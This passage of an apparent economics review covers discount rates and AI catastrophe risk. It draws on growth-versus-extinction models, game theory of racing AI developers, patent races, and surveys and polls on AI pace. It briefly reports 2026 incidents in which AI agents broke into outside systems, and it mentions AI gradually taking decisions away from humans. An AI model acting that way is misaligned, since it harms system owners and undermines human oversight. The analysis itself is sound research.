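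In the 2024 model, this objection concerns β, the effect of safety spending on the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the curve easy to see, and the chance of survival depends heavily on them. If β were 1.2 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged, the chance of survival would fall from 65% to about 14%. If β were 3, it would be about 80%. If β were 1 or less, no amount of growth would help, because lowering the hazard would require people to keep consuming less and less.

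There is also no good reason to expect α and β to stay the same for centuries. Safety research might achieve little today and much more later, or society might switch to safer ways of producing the same goods. A new technology could also suddenly make safety more expensive. Even good historical estimates of α and β would therefore be of little use for predicting AI risk. A smooth formula also can't represent a single invention that is dangerous as soon as one careless or malicious group has it.

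The most reliable part of the argument is that richer people should be willing to pay more to survive. Whether the extra money would reduce the risk enough depends on the technology. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the danger.

The argument also assumes that people will still be able to change course once they become willing to pay for safety. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, describes the Kuznets curve as a result for an economy where humans are still in charge. If AI gradually took important decisions away from people, their growing wealth and concern for safety might have little effect.

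### No world planner

Thorstad also objects that no single planner makes decisions for the whole world. Safety from extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it no matter who provides it. Each country bears its own sacrifices in full but receives only part of the benefit, so each would rather other countries made the sacrifices.

Suppose the simulation instead has five equal countries that each choose their own safety spending and count only the benefit to their own people. Each then gives V a fifth of its proper weight. They start spending on safety in about 80 years instead of 25, the hazard peaks at about 0.5% a year, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to about 26%. With twenty equal countries, the chance of survival falls to about 2%.

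In this example the hazard still begins to fall eventually, because every country keeps getting richer. Faster growth would still improve the chance of survival. The lack of coordination therefore weakens the conclusion that the world will probably become safe in time, but leaves the case for faster growth mostly intact.

In practice, the effects of growing richer could be worse than this argument suggests. A country that banned a dangerous technology might see the work move abroad, in which case it would give up the technology's benefits for little gain in safety. A military rivalry could also make each side spend more on dangerous weapons as it grew richer.

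Thorstad adds that much of the harm from extinction lies in the far future, which short election cycles encourage politicians to neglect. He thinks better institutions could make governments somewhat more patient, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. The planner's discount rate would then have to be close to ordinary people's.

Climate change offers some evidence of how well the Kuznets argument works without a planner. Thorstad says it is widely accepted that growing wealth won't reduce emissions fast enough to prevent irresponsible levels of damage, though it may prevent the most extreme warming, of 10 to 20°C. Such partial success is less comforting when the danger is a single irreversible event.

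Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth. They argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting, and call for more research on how policy goes wrong. They also say that a main benefit of growth in their model is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". Anyone who uses the model to argue for faster AI should therefore expect, and presumably welcome, very strict rules later. They say their paper does not support opposing such rules altogether, and cite the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as a reaction that might be read as taking that view.

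Readers can easily miss that safety in the model requires giving up most of what the new technology could produce. 2PM's commentary, for example, describes growth as something that "builds its own seatbelts" if policymakers respond rationally, and then advises business executives to accelerate.

### What people spend on safety now

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. World output that year was about $85 trillion, so this was a little more than one dollar in every million. They think the figure greatly understates safety spending as they define it, because it leaves out income lost to regulation and probably misses much of the work to prevent both smaller disasters and existential ones.

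Spending on safety has at least risen, as the argument predicts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that three centuries ago hardly anyone had thought of a man-made existential catastrophe, so nobody was paying to prevent one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also judges that models in which societies prioritize safety more as they grow richer seem consistent with the data. But people have also learned of new dangers since then, which could have raised spending even without economic growth.

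A figure for AI would be more relevant but would need careful interpretation. Gan assumes that a developer working at full speed gives 5% of its computing power to safety research, 50% to research on stronger AI, and the rest to serving customers. These shares are a starting point for his model and don't measure what any company does. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts he uses, has suggested a minimum of 25% for published safety research. Shares of computing power also leave out what a developer gives up by delaying or withholding a product, which can be a large part of the sacrifice Trammell and Aschenbrenner have in mind.

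The planner in their simulation spends nothing on safety for another 25 years, so a low share today wouldn't refute their model. In Jones's baseline, people facing a similar danger should already be spending 15.8% of GDP. The right amount to spend now therefore depends on what each model assumes about the value of survival and how much the spending reduces the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves describe the long period without any safety spending as potentially unappealing. If the first small sacrifices are extremely effective, the planner starts spending on safety at once. They add that this change does not affect how the hazard behaves in the long run.

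For AI, the wealth may also come too late. Ten years of growth at 2% would make people about 22% richer. In the simulation, that raises the value of a year of life from 4 years of consumption to about 4.6, which isn't enough for the planner to start paying for safety. If transformative AI arrived within those ten years, most of the wealth that was supposed to make people cautious would come from the AI itself, after they had taken the risk of launching it.

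## Impatience in models of rival developers

Most of the models so far have a single decision-maker, but AI developers have rivals. With two or more developers, impatience can lead one of them to break an agreement to go slowly, because the benefits of keeping it come later. But perfectly patient developers may also race if each fears that a rival will win.

### When an agreement to go slowly can last

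Suppose two developers choose each year between holding back and racing. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of R that year. If both race, each gets P, which is lower because of the danger. If only one races, it gets T, the highest payoff, and the other gets the lowest. In a single year, racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. But a developer that races today may lose its rival's cooperation in later years.

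Let d be the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff, about 0.97 at a discount rate of 3%. Suppose both hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race forever. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating is worth T + dP/(1 − d), since the cheater gets T for one year and P in every later year. Holding back is therefore at least as good as cheating if

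d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so a developer will keep the agreement if it values next year at least half as much as this one. That allows a discount rate of up to 100% a year, far above the rate that ordinary impatience implies.

A leader with a 3% discount rate and a 25% yearly chance of losing office, who gains nothing after leaving, has a d of 0.75/1.03, or about 0.73, which is well above 0.5. But if the rival takes k years to detect cheating, the cheater gets T for k years instead of one, and restraint requires d^k to be at least 0.5. For this leader, d² is 0.53 and d³ is 0.39, so the leader would keep the agreement if detection took two years but not if it took three. A leader with the same discount rate and no chance of losing office would keep it even if detection took 23 years.

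Restraint is possible only if both sides are patient enough. If one leader is insecure and can hide a racing programme for three years, a patient rival who knows this should race too. Even when both sides are patient, restraint isn't guaranteed, because racing is still the best reply if each developer expects the other to race.

### A race that somebody can win

The grim trigger works only if the developers will have time to carry out the threat. If both know when the race will end, neither can punish cheating in the final year, so both race then. Since they will race in the final year anyway, they have nothing to lose by cheating the year before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start.

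An uncertain ending also weakens the threat if cheating can bring it about. Suppose a year of undetected racing gives the cheater a chance w of a permanent lead, after which it collects T every year. Otherwise, the rival finds out and both race forever. Restraint now requires

d × (1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the example, a secure leader with a 3% discount rate keeps the agreement if w is below about 49%, and the insecure leader keeps it only if w is below 31%. If w is above 50%, nobody keeps it, however patient they are.

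Patience can even increase the temptation to cheat. When w is 60%, cheating is worth 3.1 more than restraint to the insecure leader and 15.3 more to the secure one, while a year of joint restraint is worth 3 to each. The difference is larger for the secure leader because that leader cares more about the later years of being ahead. The usual argument that patient rivals can cooperate is therefore weakest for a technology that might give its first developer a lasting advantage.

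### Two companies that could slow down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study restraint between two AI companies. Each chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means developing only as fast as safety improves. The companies consider only their own profits, not the harm to anyone else.

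If the companies can see each other's progress immediately, a cheater's rival reacts before the cheater builds a lead, so T no longer matters. Unless the danger is so great that racing would be an empty threat, Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing can last if and only if each company would rather pace forever than race forever.

The discount rate sometimes has no effect on that preference. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and that joint racing makes profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing. The companies will then pace only if the hazard is at least 10% a year, no matter how patient they are. The extra growth and the extra risk both start immediately and stay constant from year to year, so discounting affects them equally, as in Jones's first model.

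Patience favours pacing when the hazard rises as AI gets further ahead of safety, because the worst danger then comes later. In one example, the discount rate is 3 per unit of time (the unit is arbitrary), and both racing and pacing are stable. By the model's formulas, racing stops being stable if the discount rate falls below about 2.5, and permanent pacing becomes impossible if the rate rises above about 6.5.

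Between those rates, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own. Two equally patient pairs of companies could therefore behave differently, one racing and the other pacing, depending on what each company expects its rival to do.

Discounting matters more when companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where companies learn of a rival's new model only when it is released, after a delay. A cheater can then build up a lead before anyone responds. With the same profit figures and a constant hazard of 0.9, halving the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 more than doubles the longest delay that pacing can survive, from 0.6 to 1.4 units of time. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, which would help even if nobody became more patient.

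### Does impatience make firms spend more on winning?

In the models so far, developers choose between racing and holding back. Economists who study patents ask how much a firm will spend once it is in a race. In their standard models, spending x gives the firm a yearly chance h(x) of making a discovery, with diminishing returns. Its rivals have a combined yearly chance a. The first to succeed wins a prize W, and everyone else gets nothing. The effect of the discount rate, r, depends on when the firm pays.

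Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that the firm pays everything at the start. Its expected profit is

W × h/(a + r + h) − x.

If h′ is the extra yearly chance from one more pound of spending, the best amount to spend satisfies

W × h′ × (a + r)/(a + r + h)² = 1.

The left side is the return on the last pound spent. Raising r reduces it whenever h is less than a + r. With at least one equal rival, a is at least as large as h, so this condition always holds. A more impatient firm therefore spends less, because it pays now for a prize that comes later, and discounting makes that prize worth less.

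Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed instead that the firm pays x every year until somebody wins. Leaving out any entry fee, its expected profit is

(W × h − x)/(a + r + h),

and the best amount to spend satisfies

(a + r) × (W × h′ − 1) = h − x × h′.

With diminishing returns, the right side is positive, so W × h′ must be greater than 1. Raising r therefore increases the left side, and the firm gains by spending more. An impatient firm spends more because a firm that wins today gives up its chance of winning later, and an impatient firm cares less about that later chance.

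The example in the next table assumes that the rival's yearly chance of success stays at 20% and that a firm must quadruple its spending to double its own chance. At a discount rate of 3%, the firm's yearly chance is also 20%.

| Discount rate | Spending if the firm pays at the start | Spending if it pays until someone wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 96 | 112 |
| 25% | 82 | 131 |

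These results depend on the prize staying the same when the discount rate changes. In Loury's version, the winner receives a perpetual flow of profits, and raising the discount rate from 3% to 10% cuts the present value of that flow by 70%. The firm in the right-hand column would then spend about 85% less instead of 12% more.

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, thought it more realistic for costs to stop when a rival wins, since a beaten firm can abandon its research. AI companies have both kinds of cost. They can cut salaries, electricity and rented computing power if they fall hopelessly behind, but they have to pay for a new data centre before they know who will win. (A loser could recover part of that by renting out its chips.)

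The prize for winning an AI race would probably be a long flow of profits, as in Loury's original model, so a higher required return could easily reduce spending under either arrangement. Investors' impatience is therefore an uncertain explanation for fast AI development, because impatient investors may want results sooner but also be less willing to pay for them.

Both models also fit AI badly because they assume that a firm's past research doesn't improve its chances today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) points out that no firm can ever pull ahead under this assumption. But AI developers build on their earlier systems, and a company that falls far enough behind may give up.

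In Reinganum's model, firms can change their spending as the race goes on, and a higher discount rate may raise spending at some times and lower it at others. Impatience could also change which firms take part. *Innovation Industry Equilibrium and Discount Rates* finds that when investors demand more compensation for risk, firms already in the industry may do more research because fewer new competitors enter. The overall pace of invention can rise or fall.

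### How AI race models treat time

The best-known formal model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, does not include time. Teams choose once, simultaneously, how much safety to give up for speed, and they cut corners because winning is better than losing. They cannot be impatient because the model has no later payoffs to discount.

*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis, combines this contest with Jones's first model. It sets γ to 1 and replaces the planner with two teams that each choose how long to run AI. The leader starts with an advantage equivalent to 1.8 years of use, and the loser consumes 30% less than the winner.

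The leader runs AI for about 140 years instead of the planner's 40, and the risk of extinction rises from 33% to 75%. The leader has to keep going until the other team is so rich that overtaking is no longer worth the extra danger. The leader's expected welfare is 4.9, compared with 6 if nobody had used AI. Competition accounts for the entire difference from Jones's result.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also makes the payoff depend on who wins and whether the world stays safe. In its model, a country chooses between a moratorium and a race. If the winner's advantage is small, losing while the world stays safe can be nearly as good as winning. A country could therefore prefer a moratorium out of self-interest, even if it has no special concern for the distant future.

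Other models represent time as the length of the race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find in *To regulate or not* that if AI supremacy is achievable soon, developers who ignore safety are bound to win, which harms society. In a long race, they find regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking instead.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends this work with a prize of 10,000 for winning and a benefit of 4 from each round of development. In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 a round, far more than the regular benefit. In a long race of a million rounds, it averages only 0.01 a round.

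In the short race, unsafe development can spread even though everyone would be better off with safety. If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this happens when skipping it carries a 33% to 78% risk of disaster. At lower risks, skipping safety is better for the group too, and at higher risks, developers choose safety without regulation.

The length of a race doesn't measure a developer's patience, and adding a discount rate would change how the prize compares with the regular benefits. Over 100 rounds without discounting, the prize is worth 25 times as much as all the regular benefits together. At a discount rate of 3% a round, it is worth only about four times as much, and at 10%, almost nothing. Impatience therefore makes a distant prize less attractive, and gives people a stronger reason to hurry only if they think the prize is fairly close.

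### Telling impatience from fear of losing

When the prize is fixed, the patent formulas include the yearly chance that a rival wins, a, and the discount rate, r, only as the sum a + r. A firm therefore responds to an extra percentage point of impatience exactly as it does to an extra percentage point of risk that a rival wins.

The same is true of waiting for AI to become safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players and assumes that developers learn about safety at a steady rate. Suppose they remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. By the earlier waiting rule, a lone developer with a 3% discount rate then launches once the risk falls to 23%. If a rival has a 20% yearly chance of launching first and taking the whole prize, the developer's effective discount rate rises to 23%, and it launches at a risk of 70%, as would a lone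 developer with a 23% discount rate.

If the rival agreed to stop, the frightened developer would go back to waiting until the risk fell to 23%, while the impatient one would still launch at 70%. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that he answered, "I think so." Taken at face value, his answer suggests fear of losing, although he could give it without committing to anything because no pause was on offer.

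*Racing to Ruin* also shows how far patient firms will go. Its model has two firms that can each stop developing AI but not start again. The danger comes only from developing it, so once both stop, they can safely keep earning profits from what they have built. When the firms are level, each wants to continue as long as

proportional gain in its own profits > hazard rate.

As in Jones's first model, the discount rate drops out.

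For example, suppose two firms share a market of fixed size, and each extra year of development makes a firm's product about 10% more attractive. If the firms are level and one stops, the other's profits at first grow by about 5% a year. The hazard starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point for each year of development. Fudenberg and Koh's results imply that the more advanced firm will stop after four to five years, by which time the chance of disaster is 8% to 12%. The market never grows, so the firms together gain nothing. Both would have done better not to start, and greater patience wouldn't help them.

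The firms in this example at least stop, because each can see immediately when the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain.

Laboratory races can also hold the time horizon constant while other conditions change. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe development, which moves a player forward 1 step a round, and unsafe development, which moves a player forward 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, which gives later rounds a d of 0.8. The prize is 100 for winning the race and 4 in each round. The paper attributes unsafe choices to falling behind. Impatience can't explain that effect, because the chance of the race ending doesn't depend on who is ahead.

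*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a race with the same step sizes and stopping rule. Unsafe development always earns more within a round, and its only drawback is a growing risk that the player will lose everything, including the prize, when the race ends. The experiments vary the maximum risk but not the chance of the race ending, so they can't measure how much extra racing impatience would cause.

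## Surveys and experiments on time preference and catastrophe risk

The models discussed so far take the discount rate as given. Economists have surveyed experts about what it should be, and psychologists and pollsters have asked ordinary people about extinction and the speed of AI development. This research can be used to test some of the models' assumptions, though none of it measures how impatient AI developers are.

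### What experts recommend

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 200 experts on the discount rate governments should use for long-term projects. The median recommendation was 2% a year, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. In a working-paper version, the mean was 2.27% and the range was 0% to 10%. The values recommended in the British review of 2026 work out at a similar rate, about 1.9%, but this isn't independent support, because Freeman and Groom wrote the review and also worked on the survey.

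The models that weigh growth against extinction imply higher discount rates for money than the experts' 2%. By the Ramsey formula, the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation give a rate of 5%, and Growiec and Prettner's baseline gives about 5.6% before AI speeds up growth.

Much of the gap could come from γ rather than from exaggerated impatience in the models. With the simulation's γ of 1.5 and growth of 2%, even a perfectly patient planner would discount money at 3%. Drupp and colleagues also found that most experts don't follow the simple Ramsey formula when they recommend a rate, so inferring a pure time preference from their answers is risky.

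The 2% figure is also meant for ordinary public projects. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the formula would give a rate of 10% even with γ at 1 and no impatience. The experts were recommending a rate for governments, which is weak evidence of the rate a chief executive uses.

### Why groups abandon their plans

A group can be present-biased even if none of its members is. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if people discount at different rates, any efficient way of combining their preferences will be inconsistent over time, unless one person decides alone. ("Efficient" means no other choice would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.) If the group adds up everyone's welfare, the inconsistency is present bias.

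Suppose two directors of an AI company make decisions by averaging their discounted benefits. One doesn't discount the future at all, and the other halves the value of a benefit for each year of delay. Launching next year would carry a 20% risk, and another year of safety work would remove it.

Today, a benefit next year has an average weight of 0.75, and a benefit the year after has 0.625. Launching next year is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, less than the 0.625 from waiting another year, so the directors plan to wait. A year later, launching at once is worth 0.80 and waiting another year is worth only 0.75, so they launch.

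Both directors have kept their original preferences, the patient one for waiting and the impatient one for the earlier launch. But as the date approaches, the impatient director's gain from launching early doubles from 0.15 to 0.30, while the patient director's loss stays at 0.20.

Voting doesn't solve the problem. Jackson and Yariv show that majority preferences can form a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The outcome may then depend on the order of the votes.

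In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), participants acted as "social planners" for groups. Three-quarters of them showed present bias, and fewer than 2% chose consistently over time. About a third behaved as if they cared only about total welfare, while the rest also seemed to care how it was distributed. The experiment supports the theory that group decisions can be present-biased even when every member's own preferences are steady. A board or an alliance of governments might thus drop a planned pause, though the laboratory stakes were small and nothing in the experiment resembled a catastrophe.

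Present bias may also be weaker for gambles than for sure things. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, both two days in advance and when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of the choice was certain. The reward from a launch that might kill everyone is uncertain, so estimates from experiments with guaranteed payoffs could overstate how much present bias favors launching. The publicity from releasing a new model is much more certain, so present bias may be stronger there.

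### Extinction and lesser disasters

Jones's planner treats extinction simply as everyone dying at once. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a related judgment with a thought experiment of Parfit's.

Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought it was greater between the second and third, since humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

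Most participants disagreed with him. The next table gives the share who agreed, in samples of 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Each participant saw only one version of the question.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% | – |
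| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| People die, but survival would lead to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and neglect the long term unless reminded of it. The basic result held in all three samples, although the effect of the infertility version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

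The question behind the 23% only separates people who value humanity's future at more than 60% of all present lives from everyone else. If only deaths counted, the first 80% would be four times as bad as the last 20%. For someone who also thinks that losing humanity's future would be half as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the last 20% counts for 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, which is still less than 0.8. That person would give the same answer as someone who gave the future no weight at all.

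In the experiment in the last row of the table, the promise of a wonderful future made extinction seem worse. This complicates the use of such a promise to argue for speed. But in the experiment humanity reached that future just by surviving, whereas supporters of rapid AI development think AI would bring it about.

### How much risk is too much?

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans and Chinese people how much priority reducing the risk of human extinction should have in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). Of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

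The first group's median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing extinction risk. This is not far below the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline, but the same people's median guess at current spending was 2%. Ord estimates that spending specifically on existential risk is about a dollar in every million, more than 10,000 times less than that guess. Even allowing for how narrowly Ord counted, the respondents probably had little idea of the sums involved.

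The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority. For 143 Chinese participants, the figures were 15% and 40%. These thresholds don't measure how much risk people would accept, since someone may rank healthcare above reducing a 20% risk of extinction and still refuse to let a company add one percentage point to it.

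Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare and education than the other participants did. Teaching 568 people to multiply the likelihood of an outcome by its value, roughly as the models assume people do, did not change their priorities either.

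Nobody seems to have asked a large sample what chance of extinction they would accept for a longer life or much greater wealth, so Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even 1% is untested. Even a good survey would give only weak evidence about a real decision to launch, because the gamble is unfamiliar and, judging by these experiments, the answers would depend heavily on the wording. A chief executive making that decision would also have rivals and investors to consider.

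### Polls on the pace of AI

Pollsters have mostly asked the simpler question of whether AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said it was, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In May, YouGov (2026) had found 71%, 27% and 2% respectively.

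Public support for slowing AI predates the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 poll of 1,001 Americans in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

In Bostrom's model, people with fewer years left should accept more risk for an earlier launch. The polls also allow a rough test of this prediction.

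Three polls give figures by age. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (Daily Beast, 2025) reports a poll by Axios and Harris that asked whether companies should get AI right even if that means slower progress. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday) gives the figure for older people in what appears to be YouGov's May poll. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) gives AP-NORC's results by age group.

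| Poll | Answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get it right, even if slower | 74% (Generation Z) | 91% (baby boomers) |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |

Only the last poll fits the prediction, and its ten-point gap is modest. The pattern was already mixed before the summer of 2026, when opinion may have shifted. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which those under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to want a slower pace. The question asked voters to choose between caution and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, so it may have measured attitudes to China as much as to AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 survey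 of 2,051 adults in which views on AI didn't closely follow age.

Mortality therefore doesn't seem to influence much what the public says about AI's pace. This doesn't refute Bostrom's model, since hardly anyone answering these polls was imagining a launch that would let them live for centuries. The published figures also don't test the model's prediction about sick people. A better survey would tell people how many years a successful launch would add to their lives and what risk it carried, vary both numbers at random, and record each person's age and health.

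### Distrust, jobs and China

People may want AI development to slow down because they trust nobody to run AI well, regardless of how they weigh the present against the future. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Among people aged 18 to 29, that share fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%.

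Young people also have more of their working lives ahead of them. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Generation Z was the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. A young worker could be impatient and still oppose fast progress, because they might lose wages next year but wait twenty years for new medicines.

Distrust might explain some of the confusing age pattern. YouGov (2026) found in February that younger adults trusted AI more than older adults did, which fits its May finding that older people most favored slowing down. But Gallup asked about trust in businesses and YouGov about trust in AI itself, and no poll here shows whether the people who lack trust are the same ones who want a slower pace.

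Rivalry also complicates the answers. CBS News found that most Americans want AI to slow down, but also that most think the United States must develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop altogether. A pause had more support in a September 2026 Politico poll of about 2,100 adults, described in Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), with 48% in favor and 31% preferring to continue. A person can want AI development to slow down worldwide and also want the United States to move faster, and a question about pace alone won't show which they would choose if they couldn't have both.

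### What AI researchers prefer

AI researchers are more evenly divided than the public. The research group AI Impacts asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred pace in 2023 | Share of 675 researchers |
| --- | --- |
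| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 38% of respondents wanted faster progress. Fear of losing a race can't easily explain that answer, because the question removes the worry that a rival will gain from one's own restraint. This makes the survey more useful here than most polls. But patient people can also have reasons to hurry, and because the question is about humanity's future, the answers are weak evidence of how much researchers want the benefits within their own lifetimes.

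The next round, in December 2024, gave almost the same split, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026): 34% wanted faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. The overall share wanting slower progress hardly changed, even though the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5% to 10%.

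AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Impatience among those people would have the most effect on AI racing.

The answers also predate the incidents of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what seems to be the same survey and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Researchers may well have become more cautious since 2024, but even a random sample of 103 would have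 a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the questions differed from those in the earlier survey.

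## Elections and terms of office

A politician who may soon leave office has a reason to prefer benefits that arrive sooner. The repeated-game models treat the chance of losing office as extra impatience, but whether politicians behave this way is an empirical question. Budgets and disaster planning provide better evidence than AI policy, which has existed for only a few election cycles.

### Booms before elections

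In 1975 William Nordhaus, who later criticised Stern's discount rate, proposed a model in which governments create a boom before each election and leave the economic pain until afterwards. *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus* (Dubois, 2016) gives a simplified version in which voters dislike unemployment and inflation, partly forget what happened early in the term, and expect this year's inflation to match last year's. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than they expect.

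Suppose a term has two periods, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 1%. Voters want output 1.5% above normal, and their discontent in each period is the square of the shortfall from that level plus twice the inflation rate. The government minimizes discontent by raising output to 0.5% above normal in the second period, just before the election. If voters remember the first period fully, the government keeps output 0.5% below normal in that period, because lower inflation then also lowers inflation in the second. If voters give the first period only two-thirds of its full weight, the government keeps first-period output 1% below normal.

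Politicians in this model do unpopular things early in the term and popular things late, so they are not always in a hurry. For AI, this would mean passing costly safety rules just after an election and announcing new benefits just before the next one.

The evidence for such booms is weak. *Political Cycles in OECD Economies*, which covers 18 countries over three decades, generally rejects Nordhaus's predictions about output and unemployment. *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States* reports little consistent evidence in American data going back to 1869. One study it describes found that economic trends shifted before elections only when recent results had been bad for the incumbent.

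Governments control budgets more directly than unemployment, and there is better evidence that elections affect budgets. In *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies*, de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023) studied 104 countries from 1993 to 2022. The deficit excluding interest payments rose by 0.6% of GDP around elections and did not fall afterwards. Governments reversed some of the extra spending, but mainly by cutting investment, which looks like short-termism because public investment takes years to produce benefits.

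This effect is fairly small, and published studies may overstate it. Cazals and Mandon (2016), in *Political Budget Cycles*, combined results from 57 studies and concluded that leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, but much less than the literature suggests.

### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

Disaster preparedness is a closer analogy to AI safety than budget deficits are. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in about 3,100 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It controls for lasting differences between counties, national conditions at each election, disaster damage and each county's previous vote.

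Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. On average, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no measurable effect on votes, even though each $1 prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

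A high discount rate alone is not enough to explain this. If the $7 saving arrived four years later, a president would need to discount the future at more than 60% a year to turn the investment down. Voters don't seem to be impatient in the usual sense either. Relief in the final year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years, and preparedness projects won none even when a president started and finished them within one term. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris.

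Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic because they are unwilling to pay for protection before a disaster has happened. (Presidents also sent more relief to counties that had supported them, so some of the link between relief and votes could run the other way, despite the allowance for earlier votes.)

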